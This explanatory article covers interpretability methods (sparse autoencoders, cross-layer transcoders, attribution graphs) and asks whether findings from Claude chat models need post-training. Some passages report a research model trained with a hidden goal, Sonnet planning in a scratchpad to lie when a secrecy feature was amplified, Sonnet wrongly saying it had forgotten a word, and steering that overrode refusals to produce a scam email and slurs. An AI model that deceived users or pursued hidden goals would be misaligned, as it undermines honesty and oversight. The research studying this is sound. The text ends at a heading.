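# What tracing the internals of deployed chat models showed that studies of base models could not

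## Base models, chat models and how their computations are traced

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. For a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT, researchers identify the quantities the model computes between the prompt and the next word, and work out how they depend on one another. For years researchers did most of this work on small models, or on models that had only learned to continue text.

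Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, then applied the same kind of method to assistants that the public was using. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) split the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of components, many of which matched a recognisable concept. Two companion papers followed ten months later. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a way to follow a single computation from component to component. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024, and to a research model that its trainers had deliberately given a hidden goal. The paper described what happens inside these models when they decline to answer, make up an answer, refuse a harmful request or comply with a disguised one.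 It is harder to say how much of this required an assistant, because a model that only continues text might contain much of the same machinery. Finding out whether it does requires understanding both how developers make assistants and what the tracing method can detect.

### Pretraining, post-training and the dialogue format

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training methods, explains that the user supplies text and the base model extends it one token at a time, until it produces an end-of-sequence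 token or fills its context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once.

A base model sometimes behaves like an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) notes that base models have difficulty following instructions precisely, but that they respond consistently when the instruction is placed in a plain template. Putting a few instructions with good answers before the new one can also get a base model to respond like an assistant. Text from the internet contains interviews, help forums and scripts, so a model that has learned to continue such text can continue a dialogue when the preceding lines look like one.

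Post-training makes the behaviour dependable. Developers train the base model further on examples of good replies, and then usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well with human raters or an automatic scorer. (The Anthropic papers call all of this finetuning.) The result is a chat model, also called a production model if the developer offers it to the public. Post-training changes the format of the model's input as well as its weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every stage of post-training relies on a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Claude's version is the Human/Assistant format, in which the user's message appears under the label "Human" and the model writes the text under the label "Assistant".

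Chat formatting can greatly affect a model's performance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small openly available base model, produces gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts because the special tokens have no meaning for it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study of how models route problems through their layers, tested each model with and without its own chat template on a sample of 200 mathematics questions. The template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a lot, so the rest of the study mostly omitted it.

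Interpretability researchers also had reason to prefer plain text because a trace needs a definite output to explain, and a sentence cut off just before its last word provides one. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method partly on an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65 percent, and the researcher can then ask what raised the probability of that token. An assistant's reply, by contrast, often opens with a courtesy and spreads its content over several sentences.

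Much of what the field wanted to understand also had nothing to do with assistants. A classic example is the induction head, a component that repeats patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", the induction head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time and raises its probability. Attention-only models with just two layers already do this, and a researcher loses nothing by studying it there. Base model families like GPT-2 and Pythia were also convenient because they were small and free to download. When a project includes both base and chat models, plain-text prompts let it treat them the same way. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' outputs to infer which ones descend from which, found that its predictions improved by one to three percent when it gave chat models raw prompts, as one would a base model.

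### Features and superposition

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, so the representation of "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and contain units called neurons.

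Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. On this view, the natural unit is a direction in the space of activations. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles, but when $D$ is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at once, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

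Templeton and colleagues make clear that both parts of this picture are hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that meaningful concepts correspond to directions, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more of these directions than they have dimensions. For anyone who accepts both, the well-defined problem is to take a large sample of activations and find a dictionary of directions, called features, such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. One feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary came from text alone.

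### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that Templeton and colleagues used is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one job, which is to take in an activation vector and give it back, having passed it through a bottleneck of sparsity. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation of the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes how strongly each of $F$ features is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

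Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a learned direction that picks up feature $i$, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts that pull against each other:

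$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \lambda S\right], \qquad R = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled activations. The squared distance $R$ penalises poor reconstruction. The sum $S$ penalises activity, and so favours descriptions with few active features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

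Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. They note in a footnote that they used the finetuned production model, not the base model, and that the method works on the base model too.

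An SAE describes which features are present at one point in the network. It doesn't show how the network computed them, because one layer's features affect the next layer's through an MLP. The MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

### The cross-layer transcoder

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes SAEs, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations, from transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A researcher can therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder and trace which features contributed to which.

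Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The encoder resembles that of the SAE:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and lets larger values through unchanged. The decoder is where the design departs from simpler transcoders. A feature that takes its input at layer $\ell'$ contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and at every later one, so the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ sums over all layers up to it:

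$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The training loss again has a reconstruction part and a sparsity part:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

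In the penalty, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is another constant. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of active features.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter explanations. Models often amplify the same piece of information over many layers, and a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, records each round of amplification as a separate step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produce a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses this chain into features in layer 1. Over a whole graph, the average path from input to output was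 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The drawback is that the CLT's causal structure differs from that of the original model, which may actually amplify the information in seven steps.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. For the 18-layer model, which had no post-training, they used only pretraining data. This difference in training data will matter below.

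### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how one prompt led to one output token. To build one, the researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier position) and the scaling factors the model uses to normalise its activations. The researcher then holds both fixed at their recorded values, which removes two sources of nonlinearity. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show information moving from "Sally" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Sally".

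Next, the researcher replaces the MLPs with the CLT. The CLT's output doesn't match the MLPs' exactly, so at every layer and position the researcher adds back the difference as a fixed vector. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and no one can interpret them. With the differences added back, this "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. For any other prompt, the researcher has to compute the differences again.

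The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors with which the model first represents them), the active features, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. Between a source feature $s$ and a later target $t$ runs an edge with the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by one. No single number in the original network corresponds to $w_{s \to t}$. It adds up every linear route by which the source's output can reach the target's encoder, directly along the residual stream or by way of the frozen attention heads:

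$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\text{dec},s}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}$$

From left to right, the formula takes the vector that feature $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, carries it to the target's position and layer, and measures how far it points in the direction $t$ responds to. The matrix $J$ carries the vector from position $c_s$ to position $c_t$, and the black triangle means that all nonlinear parts are held constant. The sum covers all the layers $s$ contributes to before $t$ takes its input. For embeddings and error nodes, which have no activation separate from their vector, the edge is the linear effect of that vector on the target.

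Because everything between features is now linear, a feature's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Because of this equation, the graph shows more than correlations. It gives a complete account of the sources of each feature's activity, although some of those sources may be error nodes.

The raw graph is far too big to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by their influence on the output over all paths, direct and indirect. They replace each edge weight by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, which gives a matrix $\tilde{A}$ of direct influence. Influence over two steps is then $\tilde{A}^2$, over three steps $\tilde{A}^3$, and the total is

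$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes that carry about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then remove edges in a similar way. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates, such as one feature for a word in capitals and another for the same word in running text. Researchers manually inspect the passages that activate each feature, label it, and group features with similar roles into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the cases they cared about. Because this work relies on judgement, the resulting diagrams may partly reflect the choices of the people who drew them.

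To check a graph, researchers intervene in the original model. They raise, lower or swap the features in a supernode and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any of these effects. They replaced a feature's normal contributions with altered ones up to a chosen layer, then let the original model run from there, usually with its attention patterns still fixed. Direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically, so they are not evidence for it. The informative results are the indirect effects in later layers and, above all, the change in the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight with this method from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

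### A worked example: the state containing Dallas

Their introductory example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or its training text might have contained "Dallas" and "Austin" together so often that it needs no intermediate step.

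The graph contains both a path through Texas and a shortcut. Features for the word "capital" feed a supernode labelled "say a capital", whose members raise the probability of capital cities in general. Features for "Dallas" feed a supernode for Texas. Both supernodes feed "say Austin", which raises the probability of the token "Austin", and both also connect directly to the output. The shortcut consists of positive connections directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

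This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic at a single node, a "say Austin" feature at the final word "is".

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.50 | +2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.40 | +1.2 |
| "Dallas" (the shortcut) | 2.0 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| a competing feature | 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| error nodes | | | +0.1 |
| Sum | | | 3.5 |

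If the feature's threshold is 2.0, an input of 3.5 exceeds it and the feature is active at 3.5. Setting the "Texas" activation to zero lowers the input to 1.5, which turns the feature off. Cutting only the shortcut from "Dallas" leaves an input of 3.0, so the feature stays active. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features themselves has a larger effect than their small direct edge suggests, because "Texas" depends on them. If "Texas" falls from 4.0 to 1.0 as a result, its edge shrinks to 0.5 and the input is again 1.5, below the threshold. The pruning step therefore has to count indirect paths. By direct edges alone, "Dallas" supplies 0.5 out of a total of 4.1 in absolute terms, about 12 percent, and seems unimportant.

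Lindsey and colleagues ran tests like these on Haiku. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and what follows from it but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

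The most convincing test swapped one state for another inside the model. The researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. The model answered "Sacramento", although nothing in the prompt pointed to California. If the answer had depended only on the Dallas–Austin shortcut, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Other swaps also worked, but features for places that are not American states had to be injected at greater strength to change the output, so the circuit seems to fit states best.

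The example comes from a production assistant but involves no assistant behaviour. The prompt is a sentence to finish, with no Human or Assistant label, as one would give a base model. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, reports that others found very similar two-step circuitry in a second closed model and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's open chat model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses almost the same sentence to illustrate its method for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features. A base model that knew the capital of Texas could probably do something similar. The harder cases are those where the behaviour itself seems to come from post-training.

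### Three ways to tell whether a finding needed the chat model

Three comparisons can test whether a study of the base model would have found a mechanism traced in a chat model. The most direct is between checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at some stage of training. The researcher runs the same prompt on the base model and on the chat model made from it, and looks for the mechanism in both. The second comparison is between formats, and the researcher runs the chat model with and without the Human/Assistant format. The third is between dictionaries, which are sets of learned features. The researcher learns one dictionary from pretraining-style text alone and another from data that include dialogue, then checks which features appear only in the second.

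Running a chat model with and without the Human/Assistant format compares prompt formats, but people easily mistake this for a comparison of checkpoints. If pretraining produces weights $\theta_0$ and post-training changes them to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, removing the labels changes the input and leaves $\Delta$ the same. The model still has every adjustment from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of those adjustments may do nothing without the labels, but others may affect whatever the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku without the format as "operating as a base model", which is fair shorthand for how the model receives its prompt but wrong if taken literally.

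| | Plain text to continue | Dialogue format |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights $\theta_0$ | the usual setting for base-model studies | possible, but special tokens may produce gibberish |
| Chat weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$ | "operating as a base model" | the assistant as people use it |

Comparing within a row isolates the effect of the format, and comparing within a column isolates the effect of the weights. A diagonal comparison, from the upper left to the lower right, gives each model the input that suits it but mixes the two effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* made this comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, giving the base model raw prompts and the chat model formatted ones. The prompts invited the model to talk about its own nature. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9 percent of the base model's outputs and 34 percent of the chat model's, and "experience" appeared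 in 15 and 35 percent respectively. The paper warns that its comparison conflates post-training with the handling of the template. It suggests that a cleaner comparison would show the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer layout. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, compares base with chat models and also switches the template on and off.

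Only Anthropic can compare Claude's base and chat checkpoints, since outsiders have access to neither set of weights. Even with access, a CLT trained on the chat model may fit the base model badly, and two CLTs trained separately will not share a list of features, so researchers would have to argue that a mechanism found in one model is the same as one found in the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for better tools that compare models feature by feature, partly so that researchers can see what fine-tuning changed. If researchers could not find a mechanism in the base model even with the best matching prompt they could devise, that would be strong evidence that the mechanism needed post-training.

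Comparing prompt formats takes relatively little work, and the Claude papers contain good examples. In the study of the hidden-goal model, Lindsey and colleagues presented 100 short questions and statements with and without dialogue labels. A feature connected with the goal was active in all 100 labelled prompts and in one of the unlabelled ones. The wording was otherwise identical, so the labels must account for the difference. Other contrasts are looser because the prompts differ in more than format. Given a plain sentence to complete about the sport of Michael Batkin, a made-up name, Haiku answers "Pickleball". Given a question about him in the dialogue format, it apologises that it has no record of him. Both comparisons link a mechanism to the dialogue format, but they can't show whether it arose before or during post-training. A base model trained on thousands of transcripts might also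 react to dialogue labels, and a change made in post-training might operate with or without them.

Comparing dictionaries can also mislead, because a dictionary's features depend on the text used to train it. Lindsey and colleagues mention that their dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few features for refusal. One explanation is that the model uses those directions almost exclusively in dialogue, which would fit an origin in post-training. But the finding concerns which text activates a feature, and it did not involve examining the base model's weights. A dictionary trained only on pretraining data can also still capture some of what happens in dialogue. The CLT for the hidden-goal model was trained without any Human/Assistant data, yet it contained the feature that was active in all 100 dialogues.

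## The view that the deployed assistant must be studied directly

People who ask whether Claude is safe mean the model that the public can talk to. They may want to know whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, or whether it would admit that it has no information about a person they ask about. A base model doesn't behave consistently in either case, because it continues whatever text it gets. On this view, researchers who want evidence about the assistant have to study it directly.

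Most steps of this argument appear in papers by Anthropic's researchers, though they don't present it as an argument against studying base models. Lindsey and colleagues attribute refusals and admissions of ignorance to finetuning. They point out that pretraining rewards guessing, since a model that has to continue a sentence about an unknown athlete does best to name some sport. Developers later train the model not to guess when it acts as the Assistant, and to refuse harmful requests. If those behaviors come from post-training, the circuits behind them may not exist in the base model, in which case studying the base model could not reveal them.

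In its announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic suggested that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". A test set is data that developers keep out of training so that they can check whether a model has learned something general or has only fitted the examples it saw. Post-training removes the bad behaviour that developers can detect by prompting the model and reading its replies. The worry is that some bad behaviour may remain that this kind of testing no longer brings out. Studying the base model can't show what remains, because the base model hasn't been through post-training.

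This reasoning holds even if post-training changes very little. If pretraining supplies 99 percent of the machinery, the other one percent could still determine whether the assistant refuses, and researchers can't learn how small the change was without examining the model after post-training. A researcher who studies only the base model and concludes that the assistant works the same way has assumed that post-training left the relevant machinery unchanged. That assumption may be correct, and it might become reasonable to rely on, but only after enough comparisons between base and chat models.

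### Opening up Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 Anthropic's team applied sparse autoencoders to a single-layer transformer, and other groups used them on somewhat larger models. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, partly because of the computing required and partly because large models might organise their activity differently. Templeton and colleagues tried it on version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024. They say this was the exact model in production when they wrote. They published the study on the web on 21 May 2024 and as a preprint two years later. Anthropic called it the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model".

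The team trained all three SAEs on the middle layer because they expected abstract concepts to be easiest to find there. The largest SAE had 34 million features. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training took less compute. The SAEs described Sonnet only partially, and could miss as much as a third of the variance in the activations.

Templeton and colleagues also found that many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Even those were too few to cover all of Sonnet's knowledge. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them.

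Whether a concept got its own feature depended heavily on how often it came up in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that a dictionary was more likely than not to contain a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one over the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, since it can combine broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

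To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, the team used steering, which means forcing the feature to a chosen value and letting the model carry on. If $m_i$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ in the SAE's training data, clamping it to $c$ times that maximum changes the residual stream from $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

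The part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct is unchanged. The team generally applied this change at every token position, mostly on prompts in the Human/Assistant format. In ordinary text $c$ would lie between 0 and 1, but interesting effects usually required values outside that range, so the team typically tried values from −10 to 10. At around ±100, the output was typically nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

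Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum. Other steering experiments overrode behaviour that Sonnet had learned in post-training. It normally declined to write an email requesting money, calling the request potentially fraudulent. With a feature for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one that asked for a million dollars. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to twenty times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot". The team found this unnerving and thought it suggested a kind of internal conflict. The steering may have promoted the abuse while the model's harmlessness training opposed it, which would be hard to see in a model without that training. But the alternation could also reflect the many exchanges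 on the internet in which one person posts abuse and another condemns it.

### Features of the assistant character

Several features were active across many different prompts in the Human/Assistant format, and many of them related to dialogue or chatbots. One was especially reliable, and in ordinary text it responds to conversations with labelled speakers ("Host", "Secretary", a character in a game) and to the idea of an assistant. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it plays an important part in how Sonnet represents its own character.

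They tested this by clamping the feature to minus two times its maximum and asking Sonnet, "Who are you?" Sonnet normally answers that it is an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic and describes its range of knowledge. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

The steered answer drops the AI identity but keeps the helpfulness, so the feature can't account for the whole character. The intervention also did more than switch the feature off. The encoder never produces a negative activation, and as the equation above shows, imposing one moves the residual stream past the point where the feature is absent, to a state it might never reach in normal use. The result is good evidence that this direction affects how Sonnet describes itself, but weaker evidence about what Sonnet would be like without the feature.

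The team also looked for features connected with Sonnet's picture of itself. They asked it four questions, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and ranked the features that were most active. As a control they asked about the weather and discarded any feature that was active there too. These were among the features that remained:

| What the feature responds to in ordinary text | A mundane reason it might be active |
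|---|---|
| Saying "I'm fine" without meaning it | The prompt asks how someone is doing |
| Ghosts, souls and angels | The prompt asks about a mind that may have no body |
| An AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity | The model is about to say what kind of thing it is |
| Being trapped or confined | Fiction about AIs often involves confinement |
| Statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions | The model is about to deny having feelings |
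| Employees doing a service job | The assistant's role is a service role |

The right-hand column contains guesses, though two of them resemble interpretations that Templeton and colleagues offer. They suggest that Sonnet may use emotion features to say that it has no emotions, and a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless. They conclude that the model builds its assistant character partly from common stories about AI, and they stress that none of this shows malicious goals or consciousness. Their control, a question about the weather, removes features that respond to dialogue in general but not those that respond whenever anyone is asked about their feelings. Putting the same questions to a fictional human would have helped to separate those features from the ones that represent Sonnet itself.

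### The request to forget a word

In the study's most suggestive case, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't do that on request, because the word is still in the text it processes for each new token. Yet Sonnet consistently replied that it had forgotten the word.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that was active just before the reply. In ordinary text, it activates on passages such as one about a man in "a terrible quandary", and neighbouring features in the dictionary concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt. When the team clamped the conflict feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet's reply included the word and an explanation that it could not actually forget information. Clamping a separate feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

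This result is attractive to anyone who wants to study the deployed model, because an assistant told a user something untrue and its internal activity contained a direction that could be used to correct it. The researchers had not been looking for a conflict feature and say they might not have predicted one. Finding it anyway shows an advantage of dictionary learning over methods that require the researcher to choose the concept beforehand. In a small comparison on seven concepts, the team also built steering directions from a few examples of each concept, by subtracting the average activation on contrasting text from the average on the examples. These directions worked about as well as the features for two concepts and failed for the other five. The researchers add that this simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

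The experiment doesn't establish that the model knew it was lying and felt torn about it. The conflict feature may have been responding to the awkwardness of the request. Turning up a feature for dilemmas should favour any reply that voices a difficulty, including "I can't really forget". The success of the honesty feature shows that Sonnet could give the accurate answer, but doesn't explain why it gave the other one. Using the conflict feature as a lie detector would also require knowing how often it is active before truthful replies, which a case study of one prompt can't establish.

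### A dictionary learned without dialogue

The model was the production assistant, but the team trained the SAEs on text that resembled parts of its pretraining data and contained no Human/Assistant dialogue. The team labelled features using example passages from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections of text, and these passages also lacked such dialogue. Templeton and colleagues warn that the passages may not clearly show features that specialise in the dialogue format.

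Under the frequency rule, the dictionary could not learn a direction that the model uses only when talking as Claude, because that direction was never active in the SAE's training text. The study was therefore most likely to miss the features most specific to post-training. It could find only features that ordinary text also activates. The "assistant" feature is in the dictionary because novels and transcripts contain secretaries and interviewers. Every prompt in Claude's format also contains the word "Assistant", so a base model given the same labels might well activate the feature too. The team report no comparison with the base model that could settle whether it does.

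They see a benefit in the mismatch. A dictionary learned from plain text gave sensible results on dialogue, and even on images, which are much further from its training data. If features carry over that well, researchers can learn something about an assistant without first collecting millions of its conversations. But this also makes it harder to attribute the findings to post-training, because a direction that appears in both plain text and dialogue probably came from pretraining.

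Anthropic's researchers write that pretraining on varied text should produce all of the more alarming features in their catalogue, including those for deception, flattery and seizing power, because that text includes countless stories about traitors, yes-men and killer robots. Finding such a feature in the assistant is therefore no reason to think the assistant is dangerous. The researchers distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Similarly, they say the feature for sycophantic praise shows only that Claude could flatter its users.

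Steering can show that a model has a capability, but not how often the model uses it. With a feature for secrecy set to five times its maximum, a level it never reached in the SAE's training data, Sonnet planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user.

Templeton and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of these features are active in particular situations, such as during a jailbreak or when someone asks Claude about its goals. They also want to know whether features could reveal that fine-tuning has made bad behaviour more likely. These questions are a better reason to study the assistant directly than the catalogue was, because base and chat models may share most of their concepts and still differ in when those concepts are active and what effects they have.

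### Why a list of features was not enough

Knowing which features are active on a prompt reveals little about how the model arrives at its answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento". They removed each active feature in turn, at each token, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

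The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so someone reading down a list of the most active features would have had trouble finding them. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer.

Removing features one by one is slow, because the model has to run again each time. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output would change along that feature's direction:

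$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. On this sentence and one other, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects of removal, compared with 0.12 for plain activations. The attributions also changed with the question. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features stayed important and the California feature did not. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and that on other prompts the method mostly found features of the input or the output.

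Even a perfect ranking by effect would not show whether one feature led to another. Readers can arrange the five features into a chain from Bryant to the Lakers, to Los Angeles, to California and so to Sacramento, but that order comes from their own knowledge of basketball. All five features come from the same layer, and activity at a given layer depends only on earlier layers, so none of the five can have caused any of the others there. A dictionary for a single layer can't show whether the chain exists elsewhere in the model or Sonnet goes from Bryant to California in one step.

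The same limit applies to behaviours characteristic of assistants, such as refusal. Attribution identified a general harm feature that contributed to the word "cannot" in one of Sonnet's refusals, but it could not show what had activated that feature or what steps connected it to the refusal. The team wrote that a truly satisfactory analysis of such features would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to.

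Lindsey and colleagues start from that point in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained their cross-layer transcoder on data that included finetuning data, which the Sonnet dictionaries had lacked. They propose that auditors look for an assistant's most ingrained traits by examining whatever is bound to the Human/Assistant format, as a hidden goal was in their research model. If such an audit found nothing wrong, they write, that would be only a very modest reason to think the model safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed the problem.

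## The view that base models already hold most of the mechanism

On this view, post-training selects and rewires what pretraining built, so researchers who study base models will find most of the assistant's parts. Pretraining text already contains poison recipes, apologies, lawyers who turn down cases and experts who admit they don't know. Post-training can use far less data. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples made a model competitive with fully trained chat models. A thousand examples can't teach a model what a weapon is or how to refuse politely, but they might teach it when to use what it learned in pretraining.

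*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a version of this view as common among AI developers. For example, a base model can write good code but often writes worse code because the surrounding text makes worse code likely. Post-training, on this view, draws out an ability the model already had.

### Base models that refuse

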